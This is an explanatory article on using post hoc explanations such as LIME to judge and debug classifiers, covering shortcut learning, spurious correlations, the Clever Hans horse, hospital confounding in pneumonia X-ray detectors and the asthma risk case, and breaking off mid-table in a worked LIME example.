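# Using explanations of single predictions to judge and debug machine-learning models

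## Two kinds of trust and the argument from explanations

An explanation of a single prediction describes why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. For an email filter, it might be a list of the words that led the filter to mark a message as spam, and for a program that reads chest X-rays, a highlighted patch of lung. Many current models are too complicated for anyone to see directly how they produce an output, so a separate procedure usually generates the explanation after training. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation. They hope that a person who sees the explanation can judge whether it makes sense, and that this judgment will help the person accept or reject the output, decide whether the model is fit for use, and repair it if it is not.

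### Classifiers and held-out accuracy

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. A developer gathers examples that already carry the right category (the label), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In symbols, with n examples, inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, training searches for a function f that makes this average small:

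(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L is a penalty that grows as an output gets further from its label. The features of f are the parts of an input that it works with, such as words, image regions or laboratory measurements.

The formula has no term for how f arrives at the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates the consequence with a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It receives photographs and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Since most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, a model can do well by using the background, and models trained on such photographs often use it. The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious association, meaning that it holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on a spurious association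 has learned a shortcut.

Before using a model, developers test it on labelled data that they kept out of training. The share of this data it gets right, called the held-out accuracy, helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but is much worse for detecting a shortcut. The held-out data usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so if water lies behind nearly every waterbird in one, the same is true in the other.

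A model can be much less accurate in use than on held-out data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% held-out accuracy. Its predictions relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the same two subjects, 819 for each, the classifier scored 57.3%, where random guessing would score about 50%. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model could rely on that correlation throughout testing and then be unable to use it at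 a new hospital.

So a good test score is evidence only under certain conditions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) lists them: the test data must represent the cases the model will be used on, those cases must not change much over time, and the metric must measure what people want from the model. The newsgroup classifier's test data did not meet the first condition, and no one could have known this from the 94% score alone.

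### Clever Hans

This failure is often named after Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in 1904 for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues tested the horse. When Hans had to tap out numbers shown on cards, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. When he wore large blinders, 89% were right if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Without noticing, questioners bent forward slightly as they waited for the taps and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the answer, and Hans stopped when he saw the jerk. When Pfungst asked for 13 taps but deliberately stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times.

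In every ordinary demonstration the questioner knew the answer, so repeating them would still have made it look as if Hans could count. To find out whether Hans was counting or responding to the questioner's cues, Pfungst had to test him with questioners who didn't know the answer.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name "Clever Hans" to classifiers. They compared two image models on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horse and car. The researchers then computed which pixels had contributed to each prediction. For horse pictures, one model used the horse and its rider, while the other relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the pictures carried a tag naming the photograph's source. Cutting out the tag weakened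 the second model's "horse" decisions considerably and left the first model's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the second model's answer from "car" to "horse". Nobody had noticed the tags in the collection until researchers looked at such explanations.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

How someone should use an explanation depends on the decision they face, and Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two. The first is whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it. The second is whether to trust a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably if deployed on new cases.

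The 2016 paper gives the example of a program that predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu and about the patient. She is a domain expert, someone who knows the subject the model predicts about, whether or not she knows any machine learning. She is deciding about one patient, but a hospital that is thinking of installing the program has to decide about thousands of patients whose records nobody has seen yet, and one sensible explanation is little help with that decision. The paper acknowledges this and proposes explaining several predictions, which a procedure selects to represent the model's behaviour as a whole.

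Trust in a model and trust in one of its predictions can be warranted separately. A good model will sometimes be wrong about an unusual patient. More surprisingly, a bad model can give predictions worth acting on. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way question, no better than chance, but does well on some groups of people and badly on others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a user can tell which predictions to take seriously, even though the model's overall accuracy is unchanged. For someone deciding about a single case, knowing whether that prediction is likely to be right matters more than overall accuracy.

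### Warranted trust and reliance

People can also trust a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a way that allows for this. A person trusts a model to do something when she believes it can do it and accepts being exposed to the consequences if it fails. They call what the model is trusted to do a contract. It might be "give correct diagnoses" or "do not discriminate by race", and a model can satisfy one contract while violating the other. By this definition there is no trust to measure when nothing is at stake, so they dismiss experiments that simply ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

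Trust is an attitude of the person, and trustworthiness is the model's ability to keep the contract. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by imagining a change in the model's ability and asking whether the person's trust would change too. If a clinician trusts a program because its screens look polished, her trust would stay the same if the predictions became much worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program happens to be excellent, and she might also trust a polished program that predicts badly.

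To apply the same idea in an experiment, researchers can measure how much people trust a model, secretly make the model worse (or replace it with one that is always right), and measure their trust again. How much their trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. The same applies to distrust. Warranted distrust is a good outcome because it lets people use an imperfect model without relying on it where it is known to be wrong.

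This sets a stricter standard than early researchers sometimes applied. Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the concern that people will not use models they do not trust, and their evidence includes a finding that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation helps if it raises trust in a model that deserves it or lowers trust in one that does not, so greater acceptance alone is not a success.

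Reliance is different from trust, and the word has two senses. Jacovi and colleagues follow the philosopher Annette Baier, who used it for our dealings with inanimate objects. A person relies on a stool to hold her weight and does not feel betrayed if it breaks. They prefer to speak of trust in AI because people tend to attribute intentions to AI systems. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of empirical studies, uses reliance to mean behavior, such as a physician accepting a medical AI's predictions. Over-reliance is then following a prediction when it is wrong. Reliance in this sense can differ from trust, since a tired physician may follow a program she doubts, and another may order a second test despite trusting the program. Because the patient's treatment depends on what the physician does, a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record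 of decisions.

### Right and wrong answers, good and bad reasons

A prediction can be right or wrong, and the reason behind it can be good or bad, which gives four combinations. The two papers that supplied the examples so far include a real case of each.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reason** | A horse recognised by the horse and its rider | An acoustic guitar taken for an electric one because of its fretboard |
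| **Bad reason** | A horse recognised by the source tag | A Ferrari taken for a horse because of the source tag |

Held-out accuracy counts correct predictions regardless of the reasons behind them. If a model is right for a good reason on a share g of the test cases and right for a bad reason on a share b, its accuracy is g + b, which does not show the size of each share. Two models can both score 94% even if one has b close to zero and the other has a larger b, made up mostly of correct predictions it will lose when the message headers are removed. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) therefore want evaluation in areas such as finance, healthcare and transport to check separately whether predictions are correct and whether models make them for the correct reasons.

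A right answer given for a bad reason is the dangerous case, because the bad reason will cause errors later. If the answer is also wrong, it already lowers the measured accuracy, and the explanation helps to find the cause.

Ribeiro and colleagues gave Inception, an image network from Google, a picture that included an acoustic guitar. The network ranked "electric guitar" first with a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" second with 0.24 and "Labrador" third with 0.21. The explanation for the top answer highlighted the fretboard. The researchers argue that this should raise a person's trust in the classifier even though the answer is wrong, because it shows that the network was not behaving unreasonably.

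The explanation gives some reason to trust the model, because a network that mistakes one guitar for another is more trustworthy if it relied on the guitar than if it relied on the background. It gives much less reason to trust the prediction. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the highlighted region supports "guitar" but hardly supports "electric". The method explains each class separately, so it does not directly show why the network preferred one kind of guitar to the other. Anyone who acted on the prediction because the highlight looked sensible would be acting on a mistake. Evidence can be relevant but too weak to settle the matter, in which case the same explanation can properly raise trust in the model and leave the prediction as doubtful as before.

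### A testable definition, and a simulated reader

The table treats reasons as simply good or bad, when most predictions rest on a mixture. A classifier of book reviews may weigh hundreds of words, a few of which should have no say. When do those few spoil the prediction? Ribeiro and colleagues answer with a definition that a computer can check. Let U be the set of features that should not count. A prediction on an input x is untrustworthy if deleting those features changes it:

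f(x without U) ≠ f(x)

If the prediction stays the same, it is trustworthy, even though some bad features may have contributed to it. The definition concerns only the basis of a prediction, so a wrong prediction can still be trustworthy. The guitar prediction is an example, if the fretboard is an acceptable feature to use.

The researchers used the definition to test whether explanations carry enough information to tell trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones. They trained classifiers to label product reviews as positive or negative, using two collections of 2,000 reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, each split into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, then applied the definition to establish whether each test prediction was in fact trustworthy. A short program simulated a reader who knew which features were untrustworthy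 but saw the classifier's reasoning only through an explanation naming up to ten features. The program used that explanation to decide whether to trust each prediction.

The experiment compared four explanation methods. LIME, the paper's own method, fits a simple weighted model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. The Parzen method approximates the whole classifier and takes the slope of that approximation at the input. A greedy method removes the most influential features one at a time until the prediction flips, and a random method picks features at random. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy and the share of trustworthy predictions that the reader trusted. A perfect reader scores 100. The averages over 100 runs were as follows.

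| Reviews and classifier | LIME | Parzen | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 96.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 14.8 |
| Books, random forest | 96.2 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| Books, support vector machine | 96.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 14.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 96.6 | 87.0 | 52.4 | 14.2 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 14.3 |
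| DVDs, random forest | 96.1 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 95.6 | 87.3 | 55.1 | 14.4 |

LIME comes first in every row, but the two right-hand columns exaggerate its lead. LIME and Parzen give each feature a weight, so the simulated reader could subtract the forbidden features from the explanation and distrust the prediction only if the result flipped. Greedy and random explanations have no such weights, so the reader distrusted any prediction whose explanation included a forbidden feature. With a quarter of the features forbidden and ten drawn at random, the chance that none of the ten is forbidden is about 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, so a reader following that rule distrusts nearly every prediction. The fair comparison is with Parzen, which LIME beats by 1.9 to 12.6 points.

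The simulated reader also knew which features should not affect a prediction, noticed every one that the explanation named, and always acted on what it saw. The scores are therefore evidence that the explanations were accurate enough to be useful to such an ideal reader. Experiments with people are needed to show whether a doctor or a loan officer resembles that reader.

### The argument in five premises

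The proposal to judge models by their explanations depends on an argument that the 2016 paper does not set out step by step. The argument needs these premises.

1. The explanation is faithful: it correctly describes what the model used to reach its prediction.
2. The cases that somebody inspects reveal the fault, if the model has one.
3. The reader can tell a good reason from a bad one.
4. The reader's reliance on the model changes accordingly.
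5. Developers can remove a known fault and check that it is gone.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust that comes from a model's record from trust that comes from its reasoning. A patient may likewise trust a doctor for her long history of correct diagnoses or for the respectable studies she cites. They argue that the second kind of trust arises only if the user understands the model's true reasoning process and finds that it matches her own idea of acceptable reasoning. This requires an explanation that is faithful to that process and a user who has some standard for judging it. An explanation that merely looks reasonable, which researchers call plausible, is not enough.

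Different conclusions need different premises, and rejecting a single prediction requires the least. The doctor already has the case in front of her, so nobody has to search for it, and nobody has to fix the program. She needs a faithful explanation, enough knowledge to see that the reason is bad, and the willingness to act on that judgment (premises 1, 3 and 4). A bad reason does not show that the prediction is false, since the tagged horses really were horses, but it does give her grounds to return to the other evidence.

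Rejecting a model needs the same three premises and a weak form of premise 2, that at least one of the inspected cases shows the fault. Once one does, it doesn't matter how many other cases would not have shown it. Somebody still has to judge how serious the fault is and what the alternatives are. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that gains accuracy by favouring clickbait. A company might prefer a less accurate model that doesn't favour it, because clickbait can drive users away in the long run.

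Approving a model is much harder, because premise 2 now has to hold in full. A clean inspection counts in the model's favour only if it would probably have revealed a fault. If a shortcut is visible in a share p of the cases and somebody inspects B cases at random, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ᴮ. For a source tag on a fifth of the horse pictures and ten inspected pictures of horses, that is about 11%. For a shortcut that shows in one case out of a hundred, it is about 90%, and even inspecting a hundred cases would miss it more than a third of the time. Choosing the cases carefully can improve these odds if the selection method is sensitive to the fault. Unfaithful explanations also do a different kind of damage here. They can make a faulty model look sensible, so that it is approved and put into use, whereas making a sound model look foolish leads people to reject a useful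 tool.

Repairing a model requires a faithful explanation, an inspected case that shows the fault, a reader who recognises it, and a remedy that works (premises 1, 2 in its weak form, 3 and 5). A developer has to act on the finding, but the doctors who use the program do not have to change their behaviour. As remedies, Ribeiro and colleagues mention removing leaked information, such as the patient's ID number, or changing the training data. The repaired model is a new model. To approve it for use on the basis of its explanations, the hospital also needs premise 4 and the full form of premise 2.

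## What makes a learned association wrong

A model that recognises horses by a photographer's tag has clearly learned a wrong association, because the tag has nothing to do with horses. Many associations in medical records and X-rays are much harder to judge, and researchers disagree about what standard to judge them by. Premise 3, that a reader can tell a good reason from a bad one, assumes that there is such a standard.

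### A definition that depends on the task

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* offers a formal definition. A task maps some features of the data, such as the pixels of a photograph, to a target, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Let R be the set of input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If an input feature f is correlated with the target, the correlation is spurious when

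f ∉ R

The strength of the correlation plays no part in this. A feature that matches the label in every training example can still be spurious.

The contents of R depend on what the model is for. The background is irrelevant when sorting photographs of birds by their bodily characteristics. But someone who wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat would need the background, and the bird's shape would be the spurious feature.

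Spurious correlations have two origins in this taxonomy. World-induced ones exist before anyone collects data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, for example, so even a perfect sample of photographs would contain the link. Sampling-induced ones come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. These are usually accidents, but an attacker can create one deliberately by adding a small coloured patch to some training pictures and labelling them all "horse", so that the patch later triggers that answer. The remedy depends on the origin, because better data collection can remove the signature, while a larger and more representative set of bird photographs will still have water behind most of the waterbirds.

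### Leakage, confounding, sampling bias and overfitting

Researchers often use several neighbouring terms as if they meant the same thing.

Ribeiro and colleagues define data leakage as what happens when a signal that would not be present once the model is deployed unintentionally enters the training and validation data. Their example, taken from Kaufman and colleagues, is the patient ID number. A spurious association doesn't have to involve leakage. For example, the water behind a waterbird will still be there when someone uses the model.

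Confounding means that two things are correlated because a third causes both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so bright nights go with a large tidal range, but shining a lamp on the sea would not change the tide. They add that a model could predict tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night, so the correlation is useful even though it is confounded.

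Sampling bias is a fault in how people choose the examples. If a dataset combines inpatients from one hospital with outpatients from another, pneumonia will be much more common among the inpatients, and a model can learn to associate their hospital with pneumonia.

Overfitting is a different kind of failure, in which the model learns patterns that arose by chance in its training examples. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that the predicted risk appeared to drop after age 100. The data contained very few patients over 95, and the researchers suspected mild overfitting. Testing a model on held-out patients from the same hospitals can expose overfitting, but not a shortcut that works for every patient at those hospitals.

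### A pneumonia detector and two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show how large a shortcut's effect can be without overfitting. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, then tested them on held-out X-rays from the same source as the training data (internal) and on X-rays from other sources (external).

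They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

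Internal performance was significantly better in three of the five comparisons. The exceptions were the two single-hospital networks in Indiana, where the estimates are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The network scored 0.931 on X-rays from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH when each hospital was tested separately. The separate scores were about the same as those of the networks trained on each hospital alone. The higher combined score came from comparing patients across hospitals rather than from training on more data. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from NIH, partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because the labelling there counted cases in which a radiologist had only raised the possibility.

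With rates so far apart, a program could do well without looking at anyone's lungs. Suppose it ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If p is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and q is the share of the other X-rays that do, its AUC is

(1 + p − q) / 2

The overall pneumonia rates imply that p was about 0.92 and q about 0.20 in the joint test set, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a program of this kind.

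The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The heatmap that revealed the token came from this hospital-identifying network, so it shows that the information was available but not whether the pneumonia detectors used it. Bell and Wang nevertheless describe the token as something the pneumonia detector had learned.

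A further experiment gives better evidence that the detectors used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 in internal tests and 0.732 in external tests in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the external AUC fell to 0.641. The detector therefore scored higher internally and lower in Indiana when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis.

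The link between hospital and pneumonia was real in the records, and it would be useful to someone planning how many beds each hospital needs. But a radiologist at Mount Sinai already knows where she works, so a detector that raises its score because of the hospital gives her no information about her patient.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The asthma case that Caruana and colleagues describe is harder, because asthma is medically important. In the mid-1990s, a project on cost-effective healthcare trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

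The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was accurate for the patients in the records. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and, according to the researchers, the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. The same was true of patients in the held-out data, so using the rule would improve a model's test score.

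The danger comes from what the hospital would do with the prediction. Let c stand for the kind of care a patient receives. The records give

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, c) · P(c | asthma)

where the sum runs over the kinds of care that asthmatic patients actually got. To decide whether to send someone home, a doctor needs one particular term, P(death | asthma, sent home), which hardly affects the total if few asthmatic patients went home. Invented numbers make the gap visible. If 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care and 5% of them die, while 30% of the remaining tenth die without it, the overall death rate is 7.5%. That is below the 10.9% average among the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets. A program that sent asthmatic patients home because of the 7.5% would expose them to the 30%.

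The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a single weight. The project's members still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they worried about similar problems hidden in the networks. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change its sign.

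When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with a more accurate model that people could still read, they found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that early and aggressive care explained both of these associations and recommended further investigation.

Intensive care may not fully explain the asthma pattern. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a lower risk of dying within 28 days (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Because all these patients were already critically ill, access to intensive care is unlikely to explain the difference. In *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*,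 a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, asthma was also associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.78).

Doctors may admit asthmatic patients earlier, when they are less ill. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* suggests this, along with selection bias, to explain why women with chronic lung disease were less likely to die of pneumonia in hospital if they also had asthma. These patients differ from those of the 1990s, so the results don't establish what happened then. But if earlier admission contributed to the pattern, it is no better a reason to send asthmatic patients home.

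Whether a learned association is wrong therefore depends on how the model is used. A hospital should let the model use asthma as the records suggest if it wants to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients will die under its usual treatment. It should not do so when deciding whom to admit, because the same weight in the same model could then be dangerous.

### Odd associations that are sound

A strange association can be harmless. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, as one might expect, but a very large number, between 100 and 200 in a year, lowered it. The lower risk is plausible because many of these patients are on dialysis, visit the hospital once or twice a week, and receive their primary care there as outpatients.

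This resembles the asthma case, since in both a group of sick people does well because it gets a lot of care. But nobody proposes using the prediction to withdraw the dialysis patients' care. If the hospital started cancelling outpatient visits for everyone with a low score, the association would become as dangerous as the one about asthma.

With medical images, there may be no such background knowledge. If an explanation highlights a faint texture in an X-ray that no clinician has connected with the disease, the texture might be a real sign that people had overlooked or a trace of the equipment. Zech and colleagues found equipment traces within Mount Sinai itself. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from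 different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

Bell and Wang object to rejecting an association just because a human expert would not use it, since developers often build medical systems to do better than people. A model restricted to the signs radiologists already know could never show them a new one. In their review of 287 machine-learning papers, 53 (18%) treated correlations as spurious at least partly because a human expert would not use them.

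An association that nobody can explain is still worth investigating, because it may come from how the data was collected. Useful checks include whether the signal persists across scanners and hospitals, and whether it is present before treatment begins. A signal that passes these checks deserves some trust, even if its biology is still unknown.

Even a signal that experts recognize may need checking. X-rays of a pneumothorax, in which air has collected around the lung, often show the chest tube doctors inserted to treat it. Any radiologist would understand why the tube goes with the diagnosis, and the link should hold in most hospitals. But a model that looks for tubes could miss patients who have just arrived in an emergency department with a pneumothorax, because doctors haven't inserted a tube yet.

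### Causation, stability or intention

This literature contains three views of what makes an association wrong. They often agree, as they do about the hospital token, but they differ on the asthma case.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Few machine-learning researchers use that definition; Bell and Wang found that only 12 of 287 papers relied on it. A common explanation of causation is that changing the cause would change the effect. The asthma association looks genuine by that standard, because asthma led to intensive care in the hospitals of the 1990s, and that care lowered the death rate. The association would therefore pass this simple causal test even though it made the model dangerous. The link between moonlight and the tides would fail because moonlight doesn't cause the tides, although it does predict them.

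A more careful causal view is based on what happens when somebody intervenes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if A causes B and B causes C, predictions along this chain can become unreliable after an intervention, even without a confounder. Asthma, intensive care and survival form such a chain, and sending patients home breaks it by removing the intensive care. This view identifies the fault correctly, but it requires knowledge that a fixed set of records may not contain, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to obtain it.

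On the stability view, an association is wrong if it fails to hold when conditions change. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call such correlations spurious because they tend to change with shifts in real-world data. The idea is popular, with 126 of the papers Bell and Wang reviewed (44%) appealing to generalisation in some form. It is also practical, because a developer can test a model at another hospital without knowing why it might fail, which is how Zech and colleagues found the problem with their detector.

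The same test could easily miss the asthma problem. If doctors everywhere send asthmatic patients to intensive care, the association will hold at every hospital a developer tries, and will fail only once hospitals start to follow the model. To catch the problem, the developer would have to test the association under conditions where hospitals already follow the model. Bell and Wang make a related criticism, that researchers rarely specify the conditions under which an association should hold, even though no association holds under all conditions.

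On the remaining view, whether an association is wrong depends on what people intend the model to do, which is how the set R entered the definition. This explains why a model should treat asthma differently when forecasting deaths than when deciding admissions, since these are different tasks. But the formal definition sorts features into relevant and irrelevant ones, and asthma is relevant to admission because doctors want the model to treat it as a reason to admit the patient. Read literally, the definition therefore doesn't count the asthma correlation as spurious, even though the model uses asthma in the wrong direction for deciding admissions. For the definition to cover this case, R would have to contain relationships, such as "asthma raises the risk for a patient sent home", instead of features.

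Intentions can also be ill-informed. A sign of disease that nobody has noticed will be missing from everyone's list of relevant features, but that is no evidence against it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a standard that depends less on anyone's intentions: a signal is spurious if it predicts the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data for the task. For example, a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. Asthma probably isn't spurious by this standard either, since it had a great deal to do with how the pneumonia records came about.

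For the asthma case, the careful causal view is the most accurate of the three, but no one can apply it until the people who will use the model specify the decision it will inform. Testing at other hospitals is easier and catches many faults, so it is still worth doing, though passing such a test would not have made the pneumonia model safe.

This makes premise 3 more demanding than it first appears. An explanation that lists asthma as lowering risk may be faithful to the model. But to judge it, a doctor also needs information the explanation doesn't contain about how hospitals treated the earlier patients and what her own hospital will do with the prediction.

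## How an explanation of one prediction is produced

It is hard to judge premise 1, that an explanation correctly describes what the model used, without knowing how the explanation was produced. The procedures that produce explanations measure different things, although a list of words or a highlighted patch of lung can look like a direct readout of the model's reasoning.

### LIME

LIME works on any model because it needs no access to the model's internals, only its outputs for the inputs LIME supplies. Suppose the newsgroup classifier gives a message x a 0.9 probability of being about atheism.

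LIME first represents the message in a form that a person can understand, since the classifier may use long lists of numbers for words that would mean nothing to a reader. This form is a list, x′, with one entry for each different word in the message. An entry of 1 means the word is present, and changing it to 0 deletes the word. For a photograph, each entry stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, called a superpixel, and changing it to 0 greys out the patch.

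LIME then makes thousands of shortened copies of the message. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many words to keep, and then which ones. A list of zeros and ones, z′, marks which words were kept, and z is the shortened text itself. LIME runs the classifier on each shortened text and records the output, f(z).

Some copies are almost the same as the original message, while others have lost most of their words. LIME gives more weight to the similar ones:

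π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of word counts. For images, they use straight-line distance. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. An identical copy has weight 1, and a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37.

Finally, LIME looks for a simple formula that imitates the classifier on these copies. The formula is linear, so it adds a fixed amount for each word that is present:

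g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

The intercept w₀ is the formula's output when no words are present, and each other w is the score of one word. The mismatch between formula and classifier is the weighted squared loss, summed over all the copies:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The explanation ξ(x) is the formula that solves

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), with g in G

Here argmin means "the g that makes the following quantity smallest", G is the set of linear formulas, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ω(g) is zero if at most K words or patches have a nonzero score and infinite otherwise, so the reader sees at most K of them. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME chooses K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes many scores to exactly zero, and then calculates those words' scores by least squares.

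An online introduction to the method, *LIME*, gives an example with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest gave a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the explanation gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" scores of 0.14 and 0.12. The scores imply that without these words the probability should be 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and removing them did bring the forest's output close to that.

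The copies are random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and found that the top features sometimes changed from run to run. They also varied how far from the input LIME drew its samples. Their artificial data came from a decision tree in which three features determined the branch and a different set could determine the label within it. For an input on one branch, LIME at its default sampling distance mostly picked features that determined the branch. At a tenth of that distance, it picked the three features that mattered within the branch.

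### An example with two words

A simple example shows the benefit of deleting words in combination, as LIME does, and the limitation of its linear formula. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for "Atheism" if a message contains "Posting", "Host" or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. The message to explain contains both.

If someone deletes only "Posting" or only "Host", the output stays at 0.9 because the other word is still there. Anyone who tests one word at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant, although deleting both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the greedy method did badly on decision trees for the same reason, since changing one feature at a time often had no effect on the prediction.

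LIME's random copies include some with neither word. To keep the arithmetic simple, give the four combinations equal weight. The score for "Posting" is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

w₁ = (0.9 + 0.9)/2 − (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35

"Host" gets the same score by symmetry. The average output over the four combinations is 0.725, and each word is present in half of them, so the intercept is 0.725 − 0.175 − 0.175 = 0.375.

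The table compares the classifier with this formula. The last column shows a second fit that gives more weight to copies closer to the full message. The full message has a weight of 1, each copy missing one word has a weight of 0.5, and the copy missing both has a weight of 0.1.

| Words present | Classifier | Linear fit, equal weights | Linear fit, nearer copies count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.075 | 0.947 |
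| Only one | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.807 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.667 |

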